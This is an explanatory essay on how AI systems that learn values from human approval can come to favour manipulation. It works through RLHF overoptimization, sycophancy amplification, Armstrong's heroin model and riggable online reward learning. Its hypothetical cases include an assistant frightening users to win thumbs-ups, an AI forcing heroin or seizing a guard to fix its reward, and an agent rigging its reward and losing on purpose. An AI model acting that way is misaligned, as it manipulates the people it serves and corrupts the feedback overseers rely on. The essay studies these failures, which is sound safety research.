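# Manipulation as a failure of value learning from human approval

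## How does an AI learn what people want from their approval?

Value learning is the part of AI research that deals with systems that infer their aims from what people do, or from how people judge their work, instead of having those aims written down in advance. Much of this evidence is approval, meaning any favourable judgement of something the AI did, such as a good rating, a thumbs-up, a preference for one answer over another, or a plain yes. The people who give this approval have often just been talking to the AI, and the conversation can change how they judge its work.

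Suppose an assistant gives financial advice. A user asks what to do with some spare salary, and the assistant recommends a savings plan that locks the money away for ten years. It can explain the plan's fees, likely return and penalty for early withdrawal, or it can play on the user's fears by describing an old age without heating and adding that people who put this decision off usually never make it. The user then taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the assistant updates its estimate of what the user wants. That rating is its only evidence, because it can't observe the user's thoughts or see how the plan has worked out five years later.

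### Why infer an aim at all?

Writing an aim down is harder than it sounds. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook case in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is then to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. For other tasks, it isn't clear where to start. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of scrambling an egg. Most people can recognize a well-scrambled egg, but it isn't clear what formula over a robot's sensor readings would pick one out.

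The vacuum robot illustrates the difference between a reward function and a policy. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or actions, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation. Reinforcement learning searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The mistake was in the robot's reward function, since its policy collected reward very efficiently. Value learning tries to avoid such mistakes by first estimating the reward function from people and then looking for a policy that scores well on it.

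### Learning from behaviour, from judgements and by helping

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour: watch someone act, assume they act well by their own lights, and ask which reward function would make those actions the best ones. A robot that sees its owner head for the coffee machine every morning can infer that coffee scores highly for the owner. (The robot shouldn't start wanting coffee itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Its aim is to serve the owner's reward function, whatever that turns out to be.)

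Ng and Russell's reason for inferring a reward function instead of copying behaviour was that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains this with the case of a self-driving car. An estimate of what a driver cares about still applies in another town, where a copy of the driver's turns would be useless. But many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, which is why *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed.

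Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from people's judgements of behaviour, which helps when people can recognise good behaviour but can't perform it. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side. The current policy acted in a simulated world and produced recordings. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one or called a tie. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign scores that predicted the person's picks, and the policy trained on those scores in place of a hand-written reward. A typical comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a good reward formula. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model estimated scores for the rest.

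Chatbot developers adopted the scheme, using written answers instead of clips. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF, on top of pretraining and fine-tuning, as part of the dominant way to train general AI assistants. A clip of a simulated robot jumping has very little effect on the person watching it, but advice about savings addresses its reader directly and may leave them frightened or flattered by the time they rate it.

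In the assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, a human and a robot work on the same task and receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human wants. The human knows what that is, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over the possibilities. Because the robot can do well only by helping the human, it has a reason to find out what would help.

In one of their examples, the human makes two office items, and the robot then makes either ninety paperclips, ninety staples, or fifty of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Alone, the human would make two paperclips. But a robot that takes this choice at face value will infer a strong preference for paperclips and make ninety of them, worth 46.8 to the human, when fifty of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to make one of each. This slightly lowers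 the value of the human's own output, from 1.04 to 1.00, but lets the robot infer that the human values the two items about equally. Human behaviour in an assistance game is partly communication, and a good robot interprets it that way.

Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the idea up to building houses in the computer game Minecraft, with around 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Paired with a simulated player, their assistant built about 27% of the goal structure and cut the player's own building actions from roughly 200 to 158. They argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since the assistant's score depends on what the person really wants and not on the person's feedback. That seems right inside the game, where the training program had a record of the goal house and could compute the true score. No such record exists of what a user really wants from a savings plan, so an assistant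 helping with one would have to rely on a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences, beliefs and biases produce the approval it observes.

### The approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, has also proposed an agent that chooses actions by predicting its overseer's approval and has no goal in the ordinary sense. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, he calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Before each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

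Christiano's reasons concerned safety. A goal-directed system with the wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem, because anyone who found it would interfere. He expects an approval-directed system to fail less severely. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, the agent will be lackadaisical, and people would soon notice. The designers also don't have to get everything right at the start, since Arthur will accept changes to its own design if Hugh approves of them. In a companion piece, *Act based agents*, Christiano adds that even a very rough model of people helps a lot, because an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that users would not approve of an action that kills them.

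The drawback is that Arthur, the AI, acts only on what looks good to both it and Hugh, the person whose approval it seeks, so the less able of the two limits how well Arthur can do. In chess, for example, Arthur should make good moves, but Hugh may not recognise them. Christiano replies that Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after long thought, with powerful computers and many assistants, so the real Hugh doesn't have to do that work.

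Arthur might be able to get high ratings by manipulating Hugh. Christiano noticed that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent trying to maximise his approval might find and take those actions. The incentive to manipulate Hugh depends largely on when he judges. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* discusses a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. If an agent maximises the evaluation that a human eventually gives, manipulating the human is a good way to get a high one. If the agent instead has the current human evaluate its plans, the plan "brainwash Hugh" scores badly, because Hugh hasn't been brainwashed when he considers it. However, no real person could vet the billions of plans involved, so the agent needs a learned substitute for Hugh, and the essay offers no solution for cases where the substitute and the real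 Hugh disagree. The substitute would also have to be learned from some set of ratings, and everyday ratings come after the act. The user of the savings assistant, for example, taps thumbs-up after the sales pitch, which may already have swayed them.

### Turning a thumbs-up into evidence

To learn anything from that tap, the assistant needs a rule that connects what people want with what they choose. The standard one is the Boltzmann rule, which borrows its form from statistical mechanics. In the simple version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give, it is

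$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose, $r(c)$ is its value to that person, and the sum runs over all the available options. An option's probability relative to the alternatives rises exponentially with its value. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and when it is large the person almost always takes the best option.

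Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behaviour fit this formula once we spell out the options. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over leaving it running. They also treat reward and punishment as choices, where a thumbs-up ranks what the robot did above what the person expected it to do, and a thumbs-down ranks it below.

When there are only two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley-Terry rule, which Christiano and colleagues used for their pairs of clips:

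$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers A to B, which depends only on the gap between the two values. The probability is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of one point, and 95% with a gap of three points. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the probability that one beats the other.

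A learner uses the rule in reverse, to infer from the user's approval how good its advice was. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that its advice was one point better than the user expected or one point worse. The probability of a thumbs-up is 73% if the advice was better and 27% if it was worse. By Bayes' theorem, one thumbs-up raises the assistant's confidence that the advice was better from 50% to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. Large systems adjust a neural network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the same rule, instead of doing this calculation for every hypothesis.

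Both formulas contain only the values of the options and an allowance for error, so neither has a term for what the AI did to the judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives the Boltzmann rule by assuming that a person perceives each option's value with random noise. The 2017 experiments added a 10% chance that the rater answers entirely at random. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), $\beta$ is still a fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback in current practice.

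Random error describes a tired contractor hitting the wrong key reasonably well, but it is a poor description of fear, which pushes the user's answer in one direction and which the assistant can cause at will. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects more generally that people depart from ideal choice in systematic ways, for example by reacting to how an option is framed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "cognitive state" for what the formulas leave out, which is anything that affects how a person evaluates an action, including their beliefs and emotions. An AI's actions can change this state, sometimes along with the person's preferences. The assistant in the example above reaches 95% confidence after three thumbs-ups whether the user understood the plan or was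 scared into approving it.

### Approval, preference and interest

The user's tap on the screen is their approval. The assistant treats it as evidence of the user's preference, which is what the user wants. The user's interest is what would be good for them, whether or not they want it.

What people approve of, what they want and what is good for them can differ in several ways. A user who most wants to keep their money within reach, because their roof may need repairs next year, might still give the frightening pitch a thumbs-up. That approval is evidence for a preference the user doesn't have. Another user wants the plan but taps thumbs-down because the explanation is tedious. A third, with a large credit-card debt, might understand the plan, calmly want it and approve of it, even though paying off the debt first would do them far more good. From the taps alone, the assistant can't tell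 the user who may need roof repairs from the user with the debt, or either of them from someone whom the plan suits perfectly.

Even an assistant that learned preferences perfectly would fail the user with the debt, because that user's preference is a poor guide to their interest. The user with the roof has a different problem, which the assistant created by how it made its pitch.

If an assistant can raise people's approval with a frightening pitch, and it treats approval as evidence of what they want, it can conclude that they want the frightening pitch. It will then frighten them more, and by its own estimate it will be giving them what they want.

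## How can trusting approval lead a learner to endorse manipulation?

An assistant can come to endorse manipulation, even with no wish to manipulate, if it can choose between pitches, has a record of the approval each one gets, and assumes that approval comes only from the value of the advice.

### Picking the action with the highest approval

Suppose the user gives a score instead of a tap, and write that score as a sum:

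$$A = V + I$$

$A$ is the approval an action gets, $V$ is its value to the person, and $I$ is the effect of the AI's influence on the person's judgement. With the savings plan, $V$ depends on how well the advice suits the user, while $I$ is how much the delivery raises or lowers the score. The assistant observes only $A$ and assumes that $I$ is zero, so it treats $A$ as $V$.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose $V$ and $I$ vary independently across pitches, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. Let $V$ have a standard deviation of 1 and $I$ a standard deviation of 2, so pitches differ more in how they sway people than in how much good they do. The variances of independent terms add, so approval has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24.

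The assistant compares ten pitches and keeps the one with the highest approval. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives approximations that put the best of ten, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The winning pitch therefore has an average approval of about 3.4 when there are ten pitches and about 7.2 when there are 1,000.

Only a fifth of that is value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a score that equals the true value plus independent normal noise. With both averages at zero, it reduces to

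$$E[V \mid A] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(I)}\,A = \frac{A}{5}$$

So the most approved of ten pitches has a value of about 0.7, and the most approved of 1,000 has a value of about 1.4. The rest of their approval comes from influence. Because the assistant treats approval as value, it overrates the winner by nearly 3 points in the smaller search and by almost 6 in the larger one. Picking directly by value would have found pitches worth about 1.5 and 3.2, more than twice as much.

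This is a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Across randomly chosen pitches, the errors in approval as a measure of value average out to zero. But approval overrates the winning pitch on average, because a lucky or manipulative boost helped it win. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the regressional form of the law and suggests that it is the easiest form to overcome, since a Bayesian who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it.

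In the illustration, the correction is to divide every score by five. This corrects the estimates, but the same pitch still ranks first. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that a better estimate may not lead to a better choice, since the learner still has only the information in the original measure. To choose differently, the assistant would have to know which pitches got their approval through influence.

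### When influence comes at the person's expense

So far, the user has done reasonably well. The winning pitch gets most of its approval from influence, but its value is above average and rises as the assistant searches harder. This result depends on $V$ and $I$ being independent, and for many kinds of manipulation they probably aren't. For example, a pitch may win approval because it leaves out the withdrawal penalty, and that omission also makes it bad advice.

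Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Write $a$ for the variance of the value, $b$ for the variance of the discrepancy (here, the effect of influence) and $c$ for the covariance between them, which is negative if influence tends to come with lower value. They find that, once the learner accepts only scores above some high threshold $m$, the average value is approximately

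$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

They prove this for cases where the value varies more than the discrepancy, which makes the fraction positive. But the same fraction gives the average value at any level of approval for any pair of normal variables. In the illustration, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 4, so the fraction turns negative once $c$ falls below −1, which is when each point of influence reduces the value to the person by more than a quarter of a point on average.

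| Average cost to the person of one point of influence | Best of 10: approval | Best of 10: value | Best of 1,000: approval | Best of 1,000: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 4.6 | −1.1 |

In the bottom row, a harder search finds pitches that get more approval and do more harm. The assistant cannot detect the added harm because it has access only to the approval columns.

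Normal distributions also make extreme scores rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case where the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so very large values are much more common, and large discrepancies tend to go with low values of the goal. As the learner becomes more selective, the average value of the goal falls towards zero, the lowest possible in their set-up. The result depends on how they chose to link the two quantities, so it shows that selection can be this destructive, but not how often it is.

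Gao and colleagues observed a decline of this sort in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a reward model with six billion parameters play the person and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They drew $n$ answers to a prompt from a language model, kept the one that a smaller reward model scored highest, and checked how the six-billion-parameter model scored it. This "true" score first rose and then fell as $n$ grew, following the curve

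$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the language model usually writes. It grows slowly, from about 1.2 for the best of ten to 2.4 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from tests with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tried it on tests up to 60,000. As they point out, independent normal noise can't produce a fall, so something else must have gone wrong too. The experiment had no human judge whom the answers could frighten or flatter, however. It is evidence that selection exploits a reward model's errors, but it can't tell us how many of those errors come from influence in real training.

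Which errors get exploited depends on what the high-scoring answers have in common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this for sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $U$ be the share of the language model's usual answers that score no higher than this one. Keeping the best of $N$ answers then changes the average rate of agreement by exactly

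$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

With $N = 10$, the factor $U^{N-1}$ is about 0.91 for an answer at the 99th percentile and about 0.002 for one at the 50th. So almost all that matters is whether agreement is common among the top-scoring answers.

To test this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. On those prompts, picking from more candidates produced more sycophancy, and on the others it produced less. I think the decrease is as important as the increase, because it shows that selection has no bias of its own towards manipulation. Selection amplifies whatever the scores favour, including influence if the scores include its effect.

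### Armstrong's heroin model

An AI that picks the best of 1,000 scores may know nothing about people, but an AI that understands them in detail can make the same mistake. It can also have a reason to change a person even if it regards that person's preferences as a settled fact. *Heroin model* (2016), a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple AI for which both are true.

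The AI has two possible actions. It can force heroin on a person, which Armstrong writes as $F$, or leave the person alone, written $\neg F$. The person then responds in one of five ways:

- strongly seeking out heroin ($a{+}{+}$)
- seeking it out ($a{+}$)
- being indifferent ($a0$)
- avoiding it ($a{-}$)
- strongly avoiding it ($a{-}{-}$)

In Armstrong's story, a person whom the AI forces to take heroin will desperately seek more, and a person whom it leaves alone will moderately avoid the drug. These responses have almost no value in themselves, but they reveal what the person prefers.

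The AI starts out unsure of the person's utility function, which plays the same role here as a reward function. There are five simple utility functions, ranging from $U(++)$ for someone who likes heroin a lot to $U(--)$ for someone who strongly prefers to avoid it. Compound utility functions combine two attitudes, one that applies if the AI forces heroin on the person and one that applies if it doesn't. For example, someone with $U(++,-)$ strongly prefers heroin if the AI has forced it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Five attitudes for each case make 25 combinations, but five of these, such as $U(+,+)$, are equivalent to the simple functions, which leaves 20 new ones.

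Armstrong calls the AI's model of the human $\mu$ and chooses the simplest one, in which the person is rational and always maximizes their utility function. The table lists the four most important utility functions, with Armstrong's numbers.

| Utility function | Utility of $F$ | Utility of $\neg F$ | Predicted response to $F$ | Predicted response to $\neg F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U(++)$ | 2 | −2 | strongly seek | strongly seek |
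| $U(-)$ | −1 | 1 | avoid | avoid |
| $U(--)$ | −2 | 2 | strongly avoid | strongly avoid |
| $U(++,-)$ | 2 | 1 | strongly seek | avoid |

At first the AI knows little about how people behave, but it has a vague idea that they think heroin is bad. It also considers simple utility functions more likely than compound ones. So it gives $U(-)$ and $U(--)$ a probability of 45% each. Even if the remaining 10% all went to $U(++)$, the function most favourable to heroin, the expected utilities would be

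$$F:\quad 0.45(-2) + 0.45(-1) + 0.1(2) = -1.15$$

$$\neg F:\quad 0.45(2) + 0.45(1) + 0.1(-2) = 1.15$$

The AI leaves the person alone, which is plainly the right choice.

Now suppose that, before acting, the AI learns with certainty that people would strongly seek heroin after $F$ and avoid it after $\neg F$. This rules out $U(-)$ and $U(--)$, since a rational person with either of them would still avoid heroin after $F$. It also rules out $U(++)$, because a person with that utility would seek heroin even if the AI had left them alone. Only $U(++,-)$ fits both responses, so its probability is now 100%, however improbable it was at the start. Forcing heroin now scores 2 and not forcing it scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on the person.

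### A fixed preference that the AI acts as if it were changing

In the AI's view, nobody's preferences have changed, because $U(++,-)$ was true of the person before the AI acted and remains true afterwards. The AI's action only determines which half of it applies. This differs from riggable learning, where the AI's actions influence the conclusion it reaches. Here the AI settles on $U(++,-)$ before it acts, and would have done so whatever it did next.

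Someone who knows what heroin does would say instead that the injection overwrites what the person wanted and causes the craving that follows. *Heroin model* writes this account as a corrected human model $\mu'$, in which everyone seeks heroin after $F$ regardless of their original preferences, so the craving is no evidence about those preferences. To an observer who accepts $\mu'$, the AI is acting as if it were replacing the person's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

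One reader asked why anyone would tell an AI that heroin is bad but not that manipulation is bad. Armstrong replied that, according to the AI's model of the human, it isn't being manipulative and is doing what the person wants. A rule against manipulation would therefore do little good if the AI used the same model to apply it.

More knowledge made the AI worse because the extra knowledge was all about behaviour. While it knew little, it relied on its vague but correct belief that people dislike heroin. Accurate predictions then forced it to abandon every simple utility function, and the assumption that people are rational left only complicated ones. Any behaviour is consistent with a rational person whose utility function is complicated enough, so no further observation of behaviour would count against $\mu$. Armstrong summed this up in the comments: "you can't derive a wants from a did".

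The savings assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose it learns that users are eager for the plan after a frightening pitch but lukewarm after a plain explanation. If it assumes they always judge rationally, it will conclude that they have a compound preference, wanting the plan very much when frightened and only slightly when calm.

Several readers of *Heroin model* doubted that the person was being irrational. One imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. It is sensible to avoid such a drug before ever taking it, and to seek it afterward. Another suggested replacing the heroin with a single sock. A person given one sock may well look for another, and few people would call the gift manipulation, yet the formal structure can be the same as in the heroin case. Both examples seem right that compound preferences are sometimes real. They also strengthen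 Armstrong's case, because the AI can't tell the sock from the heroin by watching what people do next.

### The constant that behaviour can't reveal

A commenter on *Heroin model* raised a more damaging objection to the comparison between 2 and 1. The person never decides whether the AI will administer heroin, so their behaviour shows what they prefer once the AI has forced heroin on them, and what they prefer if it hasn't, but not which situation they would rather be in. Subtracting 1,000 from the heroin branch of the utility function "if the AI administers heroin, then $U_1$, otherwise $U_2$" leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. In Armstrong's example, this changes the comparison from 2 against 1 to −998 against 1, and the AI leaves the person alone.

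The Boltzmann rule from the previous section has the same property. Subtracting a constant $k$ from the value of every available option gives

$$\frac{e^{\beta (r(c)-k)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta (r(c')-k)}} = \frac{e^{-\beta k}\,e^{\beta r(c)}}{e^{-\beta k}\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}} = P(c \mid r)$$

The constant cancels when a person compares options within a situation, so even unlimited data on those choices can't determine it. A frightened user might value the plan at 5 and no plan at 0, or the plan at −5 and no plan at −10, and would take the plan either way. If a calm user values the plan at 1, the assistant should frighten people under the first set of values but not the second. The commenter concluded that Armstrong's AI had "undefined behavior", since its prior could lead it to either function.

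The commenter also looked for a version in which the person's behaviour would settle the matter. Suppose the AI causes some event $X$ whenever it gives heroin, and the person can affect whether $X$ happens. A rational person will try to prevent $X$ if it would leave them 1,000 points worse off, and try to bring it about if it would leave them better off. If they do neither, the natural conclusion is that the outcomes with and without $X$ are worth about the same, in which case the AI has no incentive to affect $X$.

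Armstrong replied that the same difficulty arises in any comparison between utility functions, which needs a normalisation rule to put them on a common scale. A rule that works between separate functions might also work between the branches of one compound function. He argued that with such a rule, the AI does pick the branch that is easiest to satisfy. He had originally thought of the model in terms of reward signals, with the AI treating a desperate search for heroin as evidence of a large reward. The commenter asked why the search wasn't instead evidence of a large penalty for going without, and Armstrong conceded that this was a good point.

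They also disagreed about the phrase "easier to satisfy". The commenter noted that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, which would make their preferences harder to satisfy. The AI might still give them the drug because they pursued it so intensely. Armstrong thought that replacing a person's hopes for art and meaning with a single desire for heroin did make the person easier to satisfy. He added that an AI could offer an addict heroin for saying that their true reward function is $r$. If the AI took the answer as rational and truthful, it could get confirmation of any $r$.

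I think the commenter is right on the narrower point. Armstrong's 2 comes from the scale for $U(++)$ and his 1 from the scale for $U(-)$, and nothing in the person's behaviour justifies comparing them. The model therefore doesn't prove that an AI which learns from behaviour will force heroin on people. But the objection doesn't affect the earlier step, in which the AI counts a craving it would itself cause as something the person wanted all along. Whether harm follows depends on the value that the designers, or the AI's prior, give the missing constant.

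Learning from ratings often fills this gap. As Shapira and colleagues note, a reward model trained on comparisons can recover the scores for a prompt only up to an added constant. Gao and colleagues set that constant by convention, so that the language model's original answers average zero. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer scores highest. If raters compare a frightening answer with a plain one and prefer the frightening one, they have directly compared the two branches, and subtracting 1,000 from one branch would no longer fit the data.

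Each user who rates the savings assistant has heard only one pitch. If the assistant counts a thumbs-up from a frightened user the same as one from a calm user, it assumes without evidence that the two ratings are comparable. It will then favor the frightening pitch whenever that pitch gets more thumbs-ups, though it can't learn from them whether the user would rather have stayed calm.

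## When does the learner gain by steering what it learns?

The AI in the heroin model reached its conclusion before it acted, so its actions couldn't change what it learned. But a savings assistant that learns during the conversation can affect what it learns, because what it tells the user affects the user's answer. That answer determines the aim by which the assistant scores its success. If some aims are easier to achieve than others, the assistant gains by steering the user towards an easy one.

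Designers could avoid this by having the AI finish learning from an expert's demonstrations before it acts. But as an essay on Arbital points out, people would like AI systems to ask questions when they are uncertain, and asking a question is an action. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while maximising it, which is what "online" means here.

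### Two ways to get a high score

In their model, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and observes something after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, $h$. The environment, $\mu$, specifies how the world would respond to any actions the agent might take. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a prior, $\xi$, that assigns a probability to each possible environment. It chooses its actions using a policy, $\pi$.

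A learning process, $\rho$, is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for reward functions, written $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. This definition is deliberately loose. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing the paper, acknowledges that it even covers an AI that writes down its own reward function and then follows it.

The value of a policy is the reward the agent can expect from whichever reward function it ends up with:

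$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

In the inner sum, the history determines both the score, $R(h)$, and how probable each reward function is. The agent can therefore raise its value by doing well on a given reward function or by producing a history that makes an easier one more probable, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these gains.

### One question, three families

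Armstrong and colleagues describe a child choosing between two careers. The child asks either the mother or the father and takes the answer as final. The answer "banker" selects the reward function $R_B$, which gives a reward of 10, and "doctor" selects $R_D$, which gives only 1 because becoming a doctor is harder. The rule stays the same, but whether the child can exploit it depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

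Suppose the child knows that the parents agree, but thinks it equally likely that both would answer "banker" and that both would answer "doctor". Asking either parent then reveals a fact that nothing the child does can change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives probabilities for reward functions from the environment alone, such that for every reward function and history

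$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The right-hand side describes ordinary learning. The agent uses its history to work out which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward function.

Now suppose the child is certain that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the reward function, and asking the mother pays 10 instead of 1. This makes the process riggable. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history so far, $h_m$, the expected reward function

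$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

is the same for every policy. This is a weighted average of reward functions. For example, $(R_B + R_D)/2$ pays half of what $R_B$ pays plus half of what $R_D$ pays. For these parents, the average is $R_B$ if the child asks the mother and $R_D$ if the child asks the father, so it depends on the policy.

Finally, suppose the parents' answers are independent and each parent is equally likely to give either one. The expected reward function is $(R_B + R_D)/2$ whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable, but it isn't uninfluenceable. In one possible family, the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". When the mother answers "banker", the child becomes certain of $R_B$ while this family is still possible, so $\eta$ would have to assign $R_B to it. When the father answers "doctor", the same reasoning requires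 $\eta$ to assign $R_D$ to it. No choice of $\eta$ can do both, so the child's career in this family depends on whom the child asks rather than on any prior fact.

Every uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction by learning a fact it can't influence. Looking at a tossed coin will make you certain of heads or of tails, but before you look, the probability you expect to give heads afterward still averages 50%. An agent that can choose which side faces up can change that average.

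The savings assistant can be in the same position as the child whose parents disagree. Suppose it knows that a user would answer "keep my money within reach" if asked plainly, but "lock it away" if first told about an old age without heating. If the assistant treats the answer as final and the locked plan is easier to deliver, it gains by frightening the user before asking.

Even a careful procedure can be riggable. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one truthful and one a liar. It is told to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure enough, to accept that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98% sure but needs to be 99% sure, it expects the answer "cake", and death would be much easier to provide. Its best policy is to stop investigating, or to seize the guard and force out the answer "death".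 Asking a guard at random and believing the answer would be a proper learning process, because it does tell the AI something about the world, though that may not be what its designers wanted it to learn.

### Why a fixed average isn't enough

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the weakness of unriggability with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward if white wins, and on tails, it plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

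The swap doesn't change the average. Without it, the agent's reward function favours white if the coin lands heads, and with it, if the coin lands tails. Each has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent always gets its reward when its opponent wins. Losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent's best policy is to swap and then lose on purpose.

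A commenter on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, a post relating the paper to earlier work, suggested thinking of the two properties in terms of treatment effects. If a drug adds a year to half its patients' lives and takes a year from the other half's, its average effect is zero although it changes every life. Unriggability would then require the average effect on the reward function to be zero, while uninfluenceability would require the effect to be zero in every case. The chess player's swap changes the reward function in every game, but the changes cancel across heads and tails.

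The two properties are still closely linked. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same expected reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. They construct it by enlarging the set of environments, if necessary with ones that could never occur, and choosing a prior over them that predicts the same observations as before.

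The parents who answer independently show what this construction involves. The four possible families are enough, but the reward functions become strange:

- If both parents would answer "banker", the reward function is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$.
- If both would answer "doctor", it is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$.
- If they would disagree, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$.

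When the mother answers "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward function is the average of $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. That average is $R_B$, as under the original rule, so the child acts exactly as before. The child is now learning a settled fact, but the fact is about reward functions that neither parent suggested.

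The theorem also applies to the chess player, so under some uninfluenceable process it would also swap and lose on purpose. Making the reward function depend on facts outside the agent's control helps only if those are the right facts.

### Worse off by every standard

A riggable process can make an agent act against every aim it might adopt. In the example of the child whose mother would answer "banker" and whose father would answer "doctor", suppose that asking the mother now lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. The banker reward function then gives 10 for asking the father and 9 for asking the mother, while the doctor reward function gives 1 and 0. Asking the father scores higher under both, but the child still asks the mother, because that leads to the banker reward function and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor reward function and a score of 1.

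A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example with heroin. If an agent forces the drug on someone, it learns a reward function that gives 5 for forcing and 7 for asking first. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a reward function that gives −1 for forcing and 1 for asking. Asking earns 2 more than forcing under either function, but the agent forces the drug because it then earns 5 under the function it learns, whereas asking would earn it only 1.

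Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this when every outcome it could produce scores lower than every outcome of some alternative policy, under every reward function the process could select. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this if it follows its best policy.

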